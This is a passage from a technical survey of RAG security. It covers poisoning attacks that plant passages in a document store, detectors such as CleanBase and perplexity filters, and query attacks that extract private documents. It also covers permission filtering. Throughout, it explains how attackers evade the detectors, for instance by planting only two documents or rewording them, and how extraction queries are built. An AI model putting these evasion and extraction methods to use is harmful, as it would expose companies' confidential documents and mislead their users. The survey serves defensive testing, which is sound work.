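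Ben-Tov and Sharif set the limit at the highest perplexity of any genuine passage, so the filter rejected none of them, and it still worked against GASLITE. Attackers can respond by including perplexity in the optimisation. Thornton's attack kept every passage's perplexity below 100 and changed at most 15% of its tokens. Li, Lupart and colleagues found that a perplexity filter was poor at separating their passages from genuine ones in Quora, a collection of very short questions. Their passages averaged 462 there, compared with 59,469 for HotFlip. Short genuine texts can also score high, because the model has little context to predict them from.

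A few strange tokens can also go undetected in a long passage because they have little effect on its average score. The software could score each fragment separately, but an attacker can then spread the tokens through the whole document. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) includes a version of HotFlip that does this.

Vector length is another sign of a planted passage. Planted passages aimed at Contriever had vectors about five times as long as those of ordinary passages, so a filter can reject anything longer than the longest vector from a legitimate passage. Ben-Tov and Sharif countered this by adding a length penalty to the attack's objective. In a system that scales every vector to length 1, an attacker gains nothing from long vectors.

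A filter can also look for vectors in unusual positions. Thornton measured each document's distance from the mean of the store's vectors, and scored the results with F1, which combines the share of planted documents found with the share of flagged documents that were planted. A perfect detector scores 1. The distance measure scored 0.182 on Wikipedia articles and 0.014 on a security forum. The score for a search for rare vocabulary fell from 0.400 on Wikipedia to 0.010 on the forum, because words typical of an attack are rare in an encyclopaedia but common where people discuss security. The example company would have the same problem with its IT department's documents.

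### Groups of similar documents

Attackers often plant several passages for the same question, and these tend to resemble each other. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches the whole store for groups of similar passages. The search needs only the documents and an encoder, which can differ from the one in the RAG system.

The program links each document to its ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. It takes a random half of these links, computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their similarities, and deletes every link in the store that does not exceed

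τ = μ + 2.5σ

The program then looks for cliques, which are groups of at least three documents in which every pair still has a link, and flags all their members. Suppose μ is 0.70 and σ is 0.06, so that τ is 0.85. Three planted e-mails with pairwise similarities of 0.92, 0.90 and 0.88 form a clique. If the attacker rewords one e-mail and the similarity of a single pair drops to 0.84, the clique disappears and the program flags none of the three. Without the threshold, the program flagged 99.5% of the legitimate documents in Natural Questions.

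Jin and colleagues tested nine attacks on six public collections. Five use simple planted instructions. The others are GASLITE, two versions of PoisonedRAG, and Phantom, whose passages are meant to be retrieved only when a question contains a chosen trigger.

| Attack | Planted documents missed, average of six collections | Missed on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Five simple instruction attacks | 0–2.0% | 0–4.6% |
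| GASLITE | 0% | 0% |
| PoisonedRAG, without access to the retriever | 5.7% | 9.6% |
| Phantom | 16.5% | 19.9% |
| PoisonedRAG, with access to the retriever | 34.2% | 72.6% |

These results depend on the detector's encoder. On Natural Questions, the detector missed 9.6% of the documents in the third row when it used Contriever-ms and 92.6% when it used ANCE.

CleanBase's false positive rate averaged just under 2%, and on Natural Questions it was 1.8%, or about 48,000 legitimate documents. Jin and colleagues argue that removing these documents does little harm because others repeat the same information, and retrieval hardly changed on ordinary test questions. They also wrote questions from documents that at least one of three detectors had wrongly flagged. On Natural Questions, the retriever found 92.6% of the source documents after CleanBase had run, down from 94.4%. But PromptGuard, one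 of the other detectors, had flagged 20 times as many documents there as CleanBase, so CleanBase had probably kept most of the documents behind these questions. The test is therefore weak evidence about what happens when CleanBase removes the only document that answers a question.

A company store may also contain far more legitimate near-duplicates than these collections do. Newsletters, successive drafts of a contract and e-mail threads that quote earlier messages could all form cliques. The collections cover Wikipedia, finance, scientific claims and arguments, but not office e-mail, so the company should measure the false-positive rate on its own store.

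The simplest way to evade CleanBase is to plant no more than two documents per question, since two can't form a clique. On a collection of financial questions, planting two documents instead of five cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG without retriever access from 42% to 29%. An attacker can also ask a language model to reword the documents, which raised the average share that CleanBase missed to 20%. An attacker who knows how both the RAG system and the detector work can optimise the documents to be less similar to each other, and CleanBase then missed 96% of them. That attack still changed 37% of answers with CleanBase in place, compared with 49% for the ordinary version with no defence.

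### Adding keyword matching

Hybrid retrieval combines vector similarity with BM25, the keyword formula on which 50 HotFlip passages had no effect. Thornton tested a weighted sum:

score = α · v + (1 − α) · b

Here v and b are the vector and keyword scores, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for each question. Suppose a planted passage has v = 1 but shares few words with the question, giving b = 0.1, while the staff handbook has 0.9 for both. With α = 0.7, the planted passage has a combined score of 0.73 and the handbook 0.90.

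Some systems combine ranks instead of scores. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) uses reciprocal rank fusion, in which a document receives 1/(60 + rank) from each list that includes it. A passage ranked first in the vector list but missing from the keyword list scores 0.016, while a document ranked second in both lists scores 0.032.

Thornton's attack plants two documents. One carries the harmful message, and the other is mostly legitimate text with phrases that place it near the first. Thornton counts the attack as an overall success when both documents reach the top results for the target question (co-retrieval) and they appear for fewer than 30% of harmless questions (stealth). The results below are for the top five.

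| Store | Retrieval | What the attacker optimised for | Co-retrieval | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security forum, 67,941 documents | Vectors only | Vectors | 38% (19 of 50) | 6% (3 of 50) |
| Security forum, 67,941 documents | Hybrid | Vectors | 0% (0 of 50) | 0% |
| Security forum, sample of 2,000 | Hybrid | Vectors and keywords | 100% (25 of 25) | 20–44% |
| Wikipedia, sample of 2,000 | Vectors only | Vectors | 100% (25 of 25) | 0% |
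| Wikipedia, sample of 2,000 | Hybrid | Vectors | 100% (25 of 25) | 0% |

The second row is good evidence that hybrid retrieval stops an attacker who ignores keywords, at least on that forum. All three weights Thornton tried, from 0.3 to 0.7, gave the same result. Adding keywords to the passages in 25 configurations also failed.

Thornton compares a 38% co-retrieval rate with a 20–44% overall success rate and concludes that hybrid retrieval still makes the joint attack harder. But these rates measure different things, and on either measure the joint attack on hybrid retrieval did better than the simpler attack on vector-only retrieval, with co-retrieval of 100% against 38% and overall success of 20–44% against 6%. The joint attack was also tested on only 2,000 documents, where planted text has less competition than among the 67,941 used for the simpler attack. Without a test of the joint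 attack on vector-only retrieval in the same small sample, we can't tell how much keyword matching hindered it.

Thornton's advice to give vectors a weight of at most 0.5 is also questionable, because the joint attack's overall success rate was lowest (20%) at a weight of 0.7 and highest (44%) at 0.3. The experiments don't measure how the weights affect the quality of legitimate results.

The Wikipedia results depend on what counts as success. Thornton reports a 0% success rate because the planted documents appeared for 92–100% of harmless questions on average, which would make them easy to notice. The outcome would be worse for the example company than that figure suggests, since every attack got both planted documents to the model and hybrid retrieval stopped none of the attacks. A general encyclopaedia probably contains few legitimate passages on computer security to compete with planted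 ones.

A third store held 156,777 documents from a network-security vendor. In three scenarios, documents written for other collections never appeared in the results, while documents optimised with the system's own encoder always ranked first or second. Thornton takes this as initial evidence that attacks depend on the corpus. But the encoder also differed, and text optimised for one encoder rarely works on another.

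Thornton did not test genetic algorithms or reinforcement learning, which can improve a passage by trial and error without gradients. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* cites an attack that uses genetic search, and Mu and colleagues list one that uses reinforcement learning.

Thornton also put the two documents into the prompts of five language models and tested each model on 15 scenarios. The attack succeeded in 46.7% of scenarios with GPT-5.3 and 93.3% with Llama 4. The mostly legitimate document had no effect by itself, but Thornton didn't test the harmful one alone. If the harmful document is enough by itself, the co-retrieval rate understates the danger. At least one of the two documents reached the top five results in 72% of the vector-only attacks.

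Hybrid retrieval is still worth using, because many search products offer it and it defeats the attack that researchers have studied most.

### Retraining the retriever

The company could also train its encoder to move planted passages away from questions. In this adversarial training, each example contains a question, a correct document and a planted document that the encoder should rank lower. In what they call a preliminary experiment, Li, Lupart and colleagues used 7,000 examples and reduced attack success by an average of 7.9% in relative terms. At that rate, an attack that worked 90% of the time would work about 83% of the time. The training didn't reduce the quality of ordinary results.

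*RAGuard* (2026) reports even less benefit on a collection unlike the training data. With 30% of the corpus poisoned, attack success fell from 0.8% to 0.7%. But the retriever found only about 2% of the relevant documents in its top five results, so it was barely working with or without the training. The company must also re-embed its whole store when it changes the encoder, and an attacker who obtains the new encoder can optimise against it.

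### Checking what the retriever returns

Checks after retrieval can do more work per document because they handle only a few. *ProGRank* (2026) reorders the results using signals from the retriever alone, without an extra language model, and leaves the text unchanged. It also notes that attacks adapted to a defence can weaken many existing methods.

Jin and colleagues compared CleanBase with two methods that retrieve extra documents and filter out suspicious ones. TrustRAG reduced average attack success to about 9%, the same as CleanBase, but the share of questions with a correct document in the results fell from 66.0% to 55.4%, and the time per question rose from 8.4 to 19.9 seconds. ReliabilityRAG writes an answer from each document separately and compares the answers. It took 163 seconds per question, and the simplest attack on Natural Questions still succeeded 85% of the time, down from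 95%. Planted documents filled about 95% of the five places in that attack, so a method that relies on the majority had little chance of stopping it.

Retrieval logs can help identify planted passages as queries accumulate. For each document, Thornton calculates the share of its appearances that are for sensitive questions rather than harmless ones. A share near 1 is suspicious. This was the best of Thornton's detectors, with an F1 of 0.632 on Wikipedia and 0.171 on the security forum. An attacker can lower the share by making the passage appear for harmless questions too, but then somebody may notice it. A legitimate page about changing bank details would also score near 1, because people retrieve it only for that purpose.

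### What to do with a flagged chunk

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when planted passages are rare. Suppose a store holds 1,000,000 chunks, 10 of them planted, and a detector finds 95% of the planted chunks but also flags 1% of the clean ones. It would flag about 10,000 clean chunks and only 9 or 10 planted ones.

| | Chunks in the store | Chunks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 10 | 9.5 on average |
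| Honest | 999,990 | about 10,000 |

Only about one flagged chunk in 1,050 is planted. For half of the flagged chunks to be planted, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%. A perplexity limit set above the perplexity of all legitimate text can come close to that rate, and it caught GASLITE's passages, but CleanBase's false-positive rate averaged nearly 2%. Ten planted chunks is a realistic number, since ten were enough to reach most questions on one topic in the *TROPT* experiment.

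Blocking every flagged chunk would remove 1% of the company's legitimate chunks, perhaps including the only copy of a contract clause. If the detector's misses are independent, there is still a 40% chance that it misses at least one of the ten planted chunks. Automatic blocking makes more sense for a check with almost no false positives, such as that perplexity limit, even though it catches only careless attackers.

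Ranking flagged chunks down does less damage when the detector is wrong, because a legitimate chunk can still appear if nothing else answers the question, but so can a planted one. In the earlier example, the planted passage scored 0.99 for the contractor's question, ahead of the handbook at 0.96 and the board minutes at 0.80. A penalty of 0.05 would put the handbook first and the planted passage second. Only a penalty above 0.19 would push the planted passage out of the top two, and the restricted minutes would take its place.

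Having people review every flagged chunk in the whole store is impractical, since 10,000 flags would take 167 hours at one minute each. Reviewing new material from outsiders is much easier, because if 500 one-chunk messages arrive each day, a 1% false-positive rate produces about five false alarms a day. The company can keep flagged messages out of the index until someone has read them, and review older flagged chunks only when the system retrieves them for questions about payments or passwords. CleanBase must compare new messages with the existing store, and in a slow attack the first two messages will already be in use before a third completes the clique.

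## Testing whether crafted questions can pull out private documents

Screening the store doesn't stop an attacker who never writes to it. The contractor in the earlier example can only ask questions and read the answers, but could still copy a large part of the company's documents by asking a long series of well-chosen questions. In tests on stores of 1,000 documents, the best extraction attacks of this kind recovered between a third of the store and nearly all of it.

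### Bulk copying and escalation

Such a figure means different things depending on who asks the questions. If a director who is allowed to read everything in the store extracts half of it, they have copied documents in bulk but gained no new access. The company would still want to know, since the director may be about to join a competitor. If the contractor extracts the same documents, every set of board minutes among them is a case of privilege escalation.

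Research on extraction mostly ignores whether the attacker had a right to read the documents recovered. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assumes one attacker who can ask anything and one private database, and it counts every recovered document alike. The other extraction papers discussed here do the same. Of the work covered so far, Arceo and Narsing's queries across tenants and *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* do test a permission boundary. The extraction papers add a measure of how fast someone can extract the documents in whatever part of the store the retriever searches on their behalf.

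Some evidence from deployed systems comes close to showing a breach of access controls. He and colleagues cite PIDE, an early attack that extracted stored text from 25 customised versions of ChatGPT with no more than two queries. They also cite GPTs-Filtor, a study that found leaked files in 618 of 1,331 such assistants, including a bank's internal audit records. The builders presumably wanted users to ask about the files without downloading them, but no software enforced that restriction.

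### The two parts of an extraction query

Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, write the query in round t as

Qₜ = Iₜ + C

where the plus sign means joining two pieces of text. The first piece, Iₜ, steers the retriever to some region of the store and changes from round to round. The second, C, asks the model to repeat what the retriever returned, and usually stays the same.

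An attack can fail to retrieve private text, or retrieve it but fail to make the model repeat it. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, tested six attacks with 200 queries each and found that overall leakage is close to the product of the two effects. The figures here are for a store of Enron company e-mails, with Gemini 3 Flash as the model. Coverage is the number of different chunks retrieved, as a share of the most that 200 queries could retrieve. A query triggers a leak if the answer reproduces roughly half or more of at least one retrieved chunk. The product column is coverage multiplied by the share of queries that trigger a leak.

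| Attack | Coverage | Queries that triggered a leak | Product | Measured leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PirateRAG: queries built from keywords in earlier answers | 88.4% | 100% | 88.4% | 88.3% |
| TGTB: random web text | 87.4% | 88.5% | 77.3% | 72.3% |
| RAGThief: continuations of extracted chunks | 69.4% | 61.0% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| IKEA: ordinary questions, with no request to repeat | 48.2% | 48.0% | 23.1% | 23.2% |
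| DGEA: queries far from extracted chunks | 15.2% | 83.0% | 12.6% | 11.2% |

The second part depends mostly on the model. PirateRAG's leakage on the same e-mails fell from 88.3% to 6.8% when DeepSeek-V3 replaced Gemini 3 Flash, while RAGThief reached 64.4%. A company could therefore pass a test with one model and fail it after upgrading to another, even with the same documents and retriever. Zhang and colleagues found that models which follow instructions better tend to leak more. Even when the model refuses, the forbidden chunk stays in the prompt, and a better-worded request may still extract it. The first part is the one to study when checking permissions.

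### Searching far from what is known

The Dynamic Greedy Embedding Attack (DGEA), which Cohen, Bitton and Nassi published in 2024, was an early attempt to steer the retriever systematically. In each round, the attacker computes a target vector far from the embeddings of all chunks extracted so far, then replaces tokens in the query until the query's embedding is close to the target, much as HotFlip replaces tokens in a planted passage. The attacker records any new chunks in the system's answer and includes them when computing the next target.

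Suppose the first query returned the staff handbook at (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the board minutes at (1, 0, 0). The direction with the lowest average similarity to both is the opposite of their mean, about (−0.89, −0.45, 0). A query with that embedding scores −0.89 against each of them and 0 against the canteen menu at (0, 0, 1), so the retriever returns the menu, a new document for the attacker, even though the query is unrelated to it.

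With three documents this works well, but real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and He and colleagues give two reasons why the method breaks down there. With so many dimensions, most points are about equally far apart, so moving away from a few known documents usually leads to empty space. The edited queries are also strings of unrelated words, whose embeddings lie far from all natural text, and the nearest documents may be ones the attacker already has. In their tests without a defensive prompt, DGEA recovered 0–16.1% of a store of medical conversations, depending on the model, while queries made of random web text recovered 7.6–23.6%.

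### Searching near what is known

The SECRET attack, designed by He and colleagues, relies on the idea that related documents form clusters. It begins by querying with random passages from a public source such as Wikipedia. When one retrieves a new document, a small language model mixes that document's content with a few elements of an unrelated text to create the next query. This query is similar enough to the document to stay in its cluster but different enough to retrieve its neighbours. The attack then continues from the retrieved documents farthest from the cluster's centre, because they are more likely to have undiscovered neighbours. After 30 queries, or when nothing new turns up, it goes back to random passages.

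The attacker doesn't know the encoder, the model or the documents. To write the second part of the query, the attacker uses one language model to propose wordings of the request and another to score the responses. This search took fewer than 16 queries to the target on average.

Each store held 1,000 documents and the retriever returned ten per query, so retrieving everything would take at least 100 queries. Across four models with system prompts that prohibited disclosing the documents, SECRET recovered 18.9–29.7% of the medical conversations after 100 queries and 34.0–49.4% after 300. In a separate test on GPT-4o mini that kept the request wording the same, random passages alone recovered 32.5% and the full search recovered 54.2%. The full attack recovered only 45.7–48.3% from that model in the main experiments, so differences of a few points between variants may be due to chance.

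The paper overstates how badly other attacks do when it says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet resists all earlier ones unaided, with refusal rates near 100%. Rates were that high only in the tests with the defensive prompt. Without it, the paper's table shows rates of 0–45%, and one earlier attack recovered 11.1% of the store.

Lyu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ALDEN*, try to learn what subjects the store covers. Their program extracts keywords from each answer, groups similar ones, and weights each group by its size. A decay rule stops the common subjects from taking over. For the next query, the program picks the heaviest subject and adds others that are as far as possible from those already picked. A language model then writes candidate questions, and each gets the score

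s = w · (1 − J)

where w is the total weight of its subjects and J is its greatest overlap with the subjects of any earlier query. A question on a common subject with w = 0.4 and J = 0.75 scores 0.10. One on a rarer subject with w = 0.2 and J = 0.1 scores 0.18, so the attacker asks that.

With 250 queries and three chunks per query, ALDEN extracted 594–688 distinct chunks of medical conversations, compared with 419–475 for PirateRAG. Giving ALDEN the true distribution of subjects improved its results only slightly, so keeping a store's subject matter secret offers little protection. An attacker can soon infer it from the answers.

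At three chunks each, 250 queries can retrieve at most 750 chunks, but the paper reports up to 1,714 leaked chunks before it removes duplicates. The program must be counting pieces of the answers rather than the chunks the retriever returns, so some of the 688 may be parts of the same chunk. The full medical collection has 200,000 conversations, and 688 would be about 0.3% of them.

*SNAPRAG*, whose attacker edits queries token by token, combines both approaches. It starts from an extracted chunk and pushes the chunk's embedding away, as DGEA does, but in measured steps. A trial run first finds how far the chunk can move within the attacker's computing budget. If the lowest similarity it can reach is 0.40 and the highest worth sending is 0.90, the program writes six queries at 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. Each query must also differ from the ones before it, so that they spread in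 different directions. The program sends the most distant query from every chunk first.

It recovered 68.5–79.3% of three stores with 2,000 queries, and 92.1% and 96.9% of two others with 1,000. Recovering half of a store took between 208 and 997 queries. The attacker's encoder differed from the target's every time. This matters less for extraction than for planted passages, which rarely work on an encoder they weren't optimised for. A planted passage has to beat all honest text for particular questions, while an extraction query only has to land near any document the attacker hasn't seen. The models in these systems were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and repeated nearly everything they retrieved.

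### Three ways to count

The percentages in these papers do not all measure the same thing. Suppose an attacker sends 200 queries, receives five chunks each time, and gets 800 different chunks among the 1,000 results. The measure used by Qi and colleagues and LeakDojo's coverage would both be 80%, regardless of the store's size. The attacker would have reached 80% of the store if it holds 1,000 chunks, but only 1.6% if it holds 50,000.

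Extraction rates also depend on what counts as an extracted document. SECRET counts a copy only if no more than about a tenth of its characters need changing. *SNAPRAG* counts one with a ROUGE-L score above 0.5, which roughly means that half the words match in the same order. *SNAPRAG*'s 96.9% and SECRET's 49.4% therefore can't be used to rank the two attacks, which also used different models and budgets.

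Word-for-word measures can also miss a leak. RAGCrawler, an attack that asks natural questions and collects facts from the answers, recovered at most 1.0% of the documents by the ROUGE-L rule, but the useful answers it received drew on 38.4–84.1% of the store. The second figure is more worrying for the example company, because the contractor doesn't need the exact wording of the board minutes to learn that the Leeds office will close in March.

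### The same attacks on different systems

DGEA is the clearest example of why a single test is not enough. In Qi and colleagues' comparison of six attacks, it retrieved the most new material, with an average of 60.9% of its results being new. In LeakDojo, the same measure was 5.8–17.1% with Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1. The encoder probably explains much of the gap. When Qi and colleagues tried every pairing of three encoders, DGEA did well only if the attacker and target used the same one. Two attacks that write natural sentences did about equally well in every pairing.

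Query rewriting may contribute as well. A query rewriter is a language model that rephrases the question before the search, and it could easily turn DGEA's string of words into something else. Zhang and colleagues averaged each result over a plain system, one with a reranker, and one with both a reranker and a query rewriter, so the averages can't show how much each module contributes. They also found that modules that keep answers more faithful to the documents can increase leakage, since a model that sticks closely to its sources reveals more of them. Lyu and colleagues found that reranking for variety barely affected ALDEN.

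How the company prepares its documents also affects how much attackers can extract. Qi and colleagues compared whole e-mails or conversations, fixed-length chunks, and short statements of the form "entity, relation, entity". Attackers got the least from fixed-length chunks, which cut passages in the middle and overlap each other. They got the most sensitive information per token from the short statements, which leave out the rest of the text.

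Existing methods move each query away from the chunks already extracted, but the queries can still resemble each other. Qi and colleagues made all six attacks stronger by also requiring each query to differ from earlier ones. DGEA rose from 60.9% to 67.2%, and a simpler attack that targets the embeddings of random Wikipedia sentences rose from 56.9% to 71.8%.

### Defences and what they cost

A similarity threshold makes the retriever drop any chunk that scores too low, even if it is among the top k. In the canteen example, the attacker would retrieve nothing with a threshold of 0.3, because the menu scored 0. In tests by Qi and colleagues, DGEA's queries mostly scored around 0.2 against the documents they retrieved, and a threshold of 0.3 made the attack much less effective. The natural-language attacks scored around 0.4 and were less affected. Nearly all the attacks failed at thresholds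 of 0.5 or more, but the share of relevant documents that honest users could find also fell steeply between 0.3 and 0.7.

IKEA's score rose from 24.5% to 31.3% with the threshold defence on, probably because the threshold removed mostly repeats. The score is the number of different chunks divided by the number of results, so removing repeats raises it. For example, if 100 results contain 25 different chunks and the threshold removes 40 results, the remaining 60 might contain 19. The score would then rise from 25% to 32%, even though the attacker got six fewer chunks.

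A threshold is less effective against SECRET because many of its queries are variations on real documents. When He and colleagues set a distance limit that removed about half of the relevant documents, the attack still recovered 24.6% of the store in the first 100 queries. Threshold values don't carry over from one encoder to another, since some encoders give even unrelated texts fairly high similarities. A usable threshold also can't keep the contractor from the board minutes, as the reworded question about office closures showed.

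He et al. also tested other defences against SECRET on the medical conversations. Extraction is the share recovered after 300 queries unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Defence | Effect on the attack | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity threshold | 24.6% after 100 queries | Removes about half of the relevant documents |
| Rephrasing chunks before the model reads them | 45.5% falls to 36.7% | A judge preferred the resulting answers in 37.1% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no loss |
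| Summarising chunks | Falls to 0% word for word | Answers preferred in 19.6% of comparisons, and most of the meaning still leaks |
| Mixing in public documents | 44.2% with a few, 33.5% with as many as private ones | The store doubles in size |
| DataSentinel, a detector of injected instructions | Caught the requests written for two of four models | Flagged 96.1% of complex but harmless prompts |
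| Comparing answers with the retrieved text | Caught nothing once the attacker asked for lightly encoded output | Can block legitimate quotation |

Summarising seems the strongest of these at preventing word-for-word copying, but it leaves much of the meaning intact. The extracted summaries had an average semantic similarity of 0.911 to the original documents. Qi and colleagues likewise found that summaries cut word-for-word copying sharply, from 100% to 4% in one test on Vietnamese medical texts. Hiding the phrasing may be enough for a publisher protecting a novel, but it does little for board minutes, where the content itself is confidential.

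Returning fewer chunks per query slows the attacker but does little else to limit extraction. SECRET recovered about 30% of the store at the theoretical minimum number of queries whether the retriever returned five chunks or twenty, but that minimum was 200 queries with five chunks and 50 with twenty. Returning fewer chunks also gives the model less to answer from.

Llama Guard 3, a moderation model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, detected none of SECRET's exchanges. In the *SNAPRAG* tests, it blocked 1.2–40.8% of queries, depending on the system, and the attack still recovered 50.7–96.3% of the stores. Because the request to repeat the chunks was the same in every system, the differences in blocking must come from something else in the text, perhaps the retrieved documents. A guard that blocks queries because of the retrieved documents will block honest users too.

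### Asking whether a document is there

Membership inference is narrower: the attacker already has a document, or knows roughly what it says, and wants to find out whether the store contains it. He and colleagues describe methods in which the attacker asks the assistant directly, compares its answer with the candidate text, or poses natural questions that only someone with the document could answer. They consider this a smaller threat than extraction because the attacker has to know what to look for. But the existence of a document can be confidential too. An employee who has seen a template for redundancy letters might use such questions to find out whether the store holds one with a colleague's name on it.

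### Running the test

A company testing its own assistant can skip the second part of the query because its retrieval logs show which chunks entered the prompt. It can count each of those chunks as leaked, which is the assumption behind Arceo and Narsing's design. The result then doesn't depend on the model or on the tester's skill at getting round refusals. For attacks that use earlier answers to choose the next query, the tester can use the logged chunks in place of the answers, which simulates an attacker whose requests always succeed.

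The tester should run the same attacks from several accounts, such as a contractor's, a director's and another tenant's, and record whether each account is allowed to read the chunks it receives. The number of forbidden chunks should be zero. The number of permitted chunks per hundred queries shows how quickly somebody could copy what they are allowed to see, and the company can decide what rate is acceptable. Combining the two counts into one extraction rate would mix access-control failures with ordinary search results.

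The set of attacks should include random text, natural questions based on earlier results, and token edits, because which works best varies from system to system. Some runs should start from sensitive subjects, because an attack that spreads its queries evenly over the store may retrieve hundreds of harmless documents, such as canteen menus, and miss the few sensitive ones.

Limiting the number of queries helps only against copying the store. If the store holds a million chunks and the retriever returns three at a time, a full copy takes at least 333,334 queries. An account limited to 200 queries a day would need more than four years, although several accounts could share the work. The same limit would not stop the contractor from seeing the board minutes, which the system returned after a single honest question.

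## Applying permissions before documents are ranked

The software has to check permissions on every search to keep the contractor away from the board minutes. It can check before the search, during it, or afterwards on the results. Any of these can keep the minutes out of the prompt, but they differ in how many permitted documents the contractor still finds. All three rely on document labels and user identities that can be wrong.

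### A test with three tenants

Arceo and Narsing tested such a check on a database shared by three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal). Each tenant had 100 documents of about 512 tokens, with some deliberate overlap in subject. The test set had 300 questions that users were entitled to ask, 300 cross-tenant probes (such as a finance user asking for engineering documents) and 90 probes containing injected instructions. They ran the set in four configurations, with and without a permission check, and with the loop of searches and model calls on either the user's side (the client) or the server.

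The main measure is the cross-tenant leakage rate, the share of queries aimed at another tenant's data that return at least one unauthorised chunk. The rate was 98–100% without a check, wherever the loop ran, and zero with one.

In the injection probes, the user tried to get the system to ignore its rules, for instance by impersonating someone or exploiting a debugging mode. Without a check, 72 of the 90 probes leaked when the loop ran on the client and 56 when it ran on the server. Plain questions leaked more often, probably because the extra wording in the probes moved the query's embedding away from the other tenant's documents. A retriever compares vectors and doesn't follow instructions. With a check, none of the 90 leaked, because the search returned no forbidden text for the model to reveal. All of these probes came from the person asking, so they didn't test instructions planted in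 a document.

The paper also reports a 52% leakage rate without a check, from a separate benchmark. That benchmark used artificial vectors, in which different tenants' documents had a similarity of about 0.95, to remove the variation from a commercial encoder. The queries seem to have been ordinary searches for a tenant's own documents, because the paper also scores how well they found the right one. If so, 52% is the rate of accidental leaks to honest users, and 98–100% is the rate when somebody asks for another tenant's data.

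Arceo and Narsing report that the check raised precision, the share of returned chunks that are relevant, from 0.200 to 0.433 in this benchmark. Giving each tenant a separate index, which also excludes other tenants' documents, left precision at 0.200. All three set-ups found every relevant document, so the check raised precision only by returning fewer chunks.

The two researchers work at Red Hat and built the check into OGX, an open-source framework formerly called Llama Stack, so they were testing their own software. The test used a stand-in login service and assumed the ownership labels were correct, so the absence of leaks mainly shows that the filter works as written. Even with zero leaks in 300 probes, the true leak rate could be slightly above zero.

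The permission check added only about 19 milliseconds to a search, 14 of them spent contacting the login service. Moving the loop to the server added about three seconds to each answer.

### Three leakage rates

The cross-tenant leakage rate covers only queries aimed at forbidden data. An auditor can also measure the query violation rate, which is the share of all queries that return at least one unauthorised chunk, and the unauthorised chunk rate, which is the share of all returned chunks that the user is not allowed to read.

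Suppose the supplier's assistant answers 1,000 queries in a day and returns five chunks for each. Twenty of the queries target another tenant's data, and 19 of those return some of it. Thirty-one ordinary queries also return unauthorised chunks. Each of the 50 queries that return unauthorised chunks returns two of them.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-tenant leakage rate | 19 / 20 | 95% |
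| Query violation rate | 50 / 1,000 | 5% |
| Unauthorised chunk rate | 100 / 5,000 | 2% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise the 2%, but a customer would need the 95% to know what another user who went looking could get. Only a rate of zero means the same thing on all three measures, provided the test includes queries aimed at forbidden data.

### Roles and attributes

The software needs a rule for who may read what before it can filter documents. A separate access control list for each document becomes hard to maintain as people join, leave and change jobs. In role-based access control, administrators assign users to roles and give each role a set of documents. A user may read any document that at least one of their roles allows. Zhong, Lentz and colleagues note in *HoneyBee* (2025) that companies typically have tens to hundreds of roles but tens of thousands of users, and that roles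 change less often than the people in them.

Attribute-based access control checks each request against a rule, using properties of the user and the document. OGX works this way. By default, it permits access only if the user owns the resource or if the user's roles, teams, projects or namespaces match those on the resource. The example company could use an attribute to let the contractor read documents for only one project, without creating a role for it. But the rules get harder to manage as tenants, roles and resource types multiply, and a mistake in a general rule can expose many documents at once.

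### Filtering before or after the search

The most direct way to separate users is to give each one an index containing only the documents they may read. This suits tenants who share no documents, but it works less well for colleagues, because separate indexes for 1,000 employees would store 1,000 copies of the staff handbook.

With a shared index, the software can pre-filter, removing unauthorised chunks before the similarity search. This is simple if the retriever compares the question with every remaining vector. Large databases usually use an approximate index instead, such as HNSW, a graph in which each vector links to others nearby. The search moves from vector to vector towards the question, so hiding the forbidden vectors may also cut the paths to permitted ones. ACORN, an index built on HNSW, gives each vector more links so that the permitted part of the graph stays connected.

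Post-filtering leaves the search alone and removes unauthorised chunks from its results. To make up for the losses, the software fetches more candidates than it needs. Suppose the assistant wants k = 5 chunks and fetches 25 candidates, and the contractor may read 1% of the store. If the readable chunks are spread at random through the ranking, the expected number among the 25 is

25 × 0.01 = 0.25

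and the chance of finding none at all is

0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.78

The contractor gets nothing in 78% of searches, even though the store may hold thousands of chunks they could read. The chance of filling all five places is about 4 in a million. Fetching 500 candidates would raise the average number of readable chunks to five, but about 44% of searches would still return fewer than five.

Zhong and colleagues use the same reasoning to model recall, the share of the best permitted chunks that a search returns. For shallow searches they estimate it as

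recall ≈ (candidates × readable share) / k

which gives 25 × 0.01 / 5 = 0.05 for the contractor. The formula also helps to explain a steep fall in the Red Hat study. Arceo and Narsing fetched five times as many candidates as they needed from sqlite-vec, a database that filtered only after the search. The last column below applies the formula to a user who can read 20 chunks at every size of store.

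| Chunks in the store | Recall in the top 5, as measured | Recall by the formula, with 20 readable chunks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The match suggests that recall fell because the user's share of the store shrank, not because of the store's size alone. A tenant who owns a third of the store would find about eight readable chunks among 25 candidates at any store size. Post-filtering is therefore worst for a small customer of a big supplier or a contractor in a big company.

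Real rankings are not random. The contractor's own project documents will often rank high for questions about that project, and recall will then be better than the formula predicts. Recall will be worse than predicted for subjects on which most documents are restricted. Zhong and colleagues leave this out of their model for simplicity.

Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that apply the filter during the search, and name pgvector, Qdrant and Milvus. They state that recall then stays at 1.000 at every size. The HoneyBee experiments also ran on pgvector, but there PostgreSQL's row-level security filtered the results by permission after the search. A company therefore can't tell from the product name which kind of filtering it gets, but it can find out by searching from an account with few permissions and comparing the results with an exhaustive search of what that account may read.

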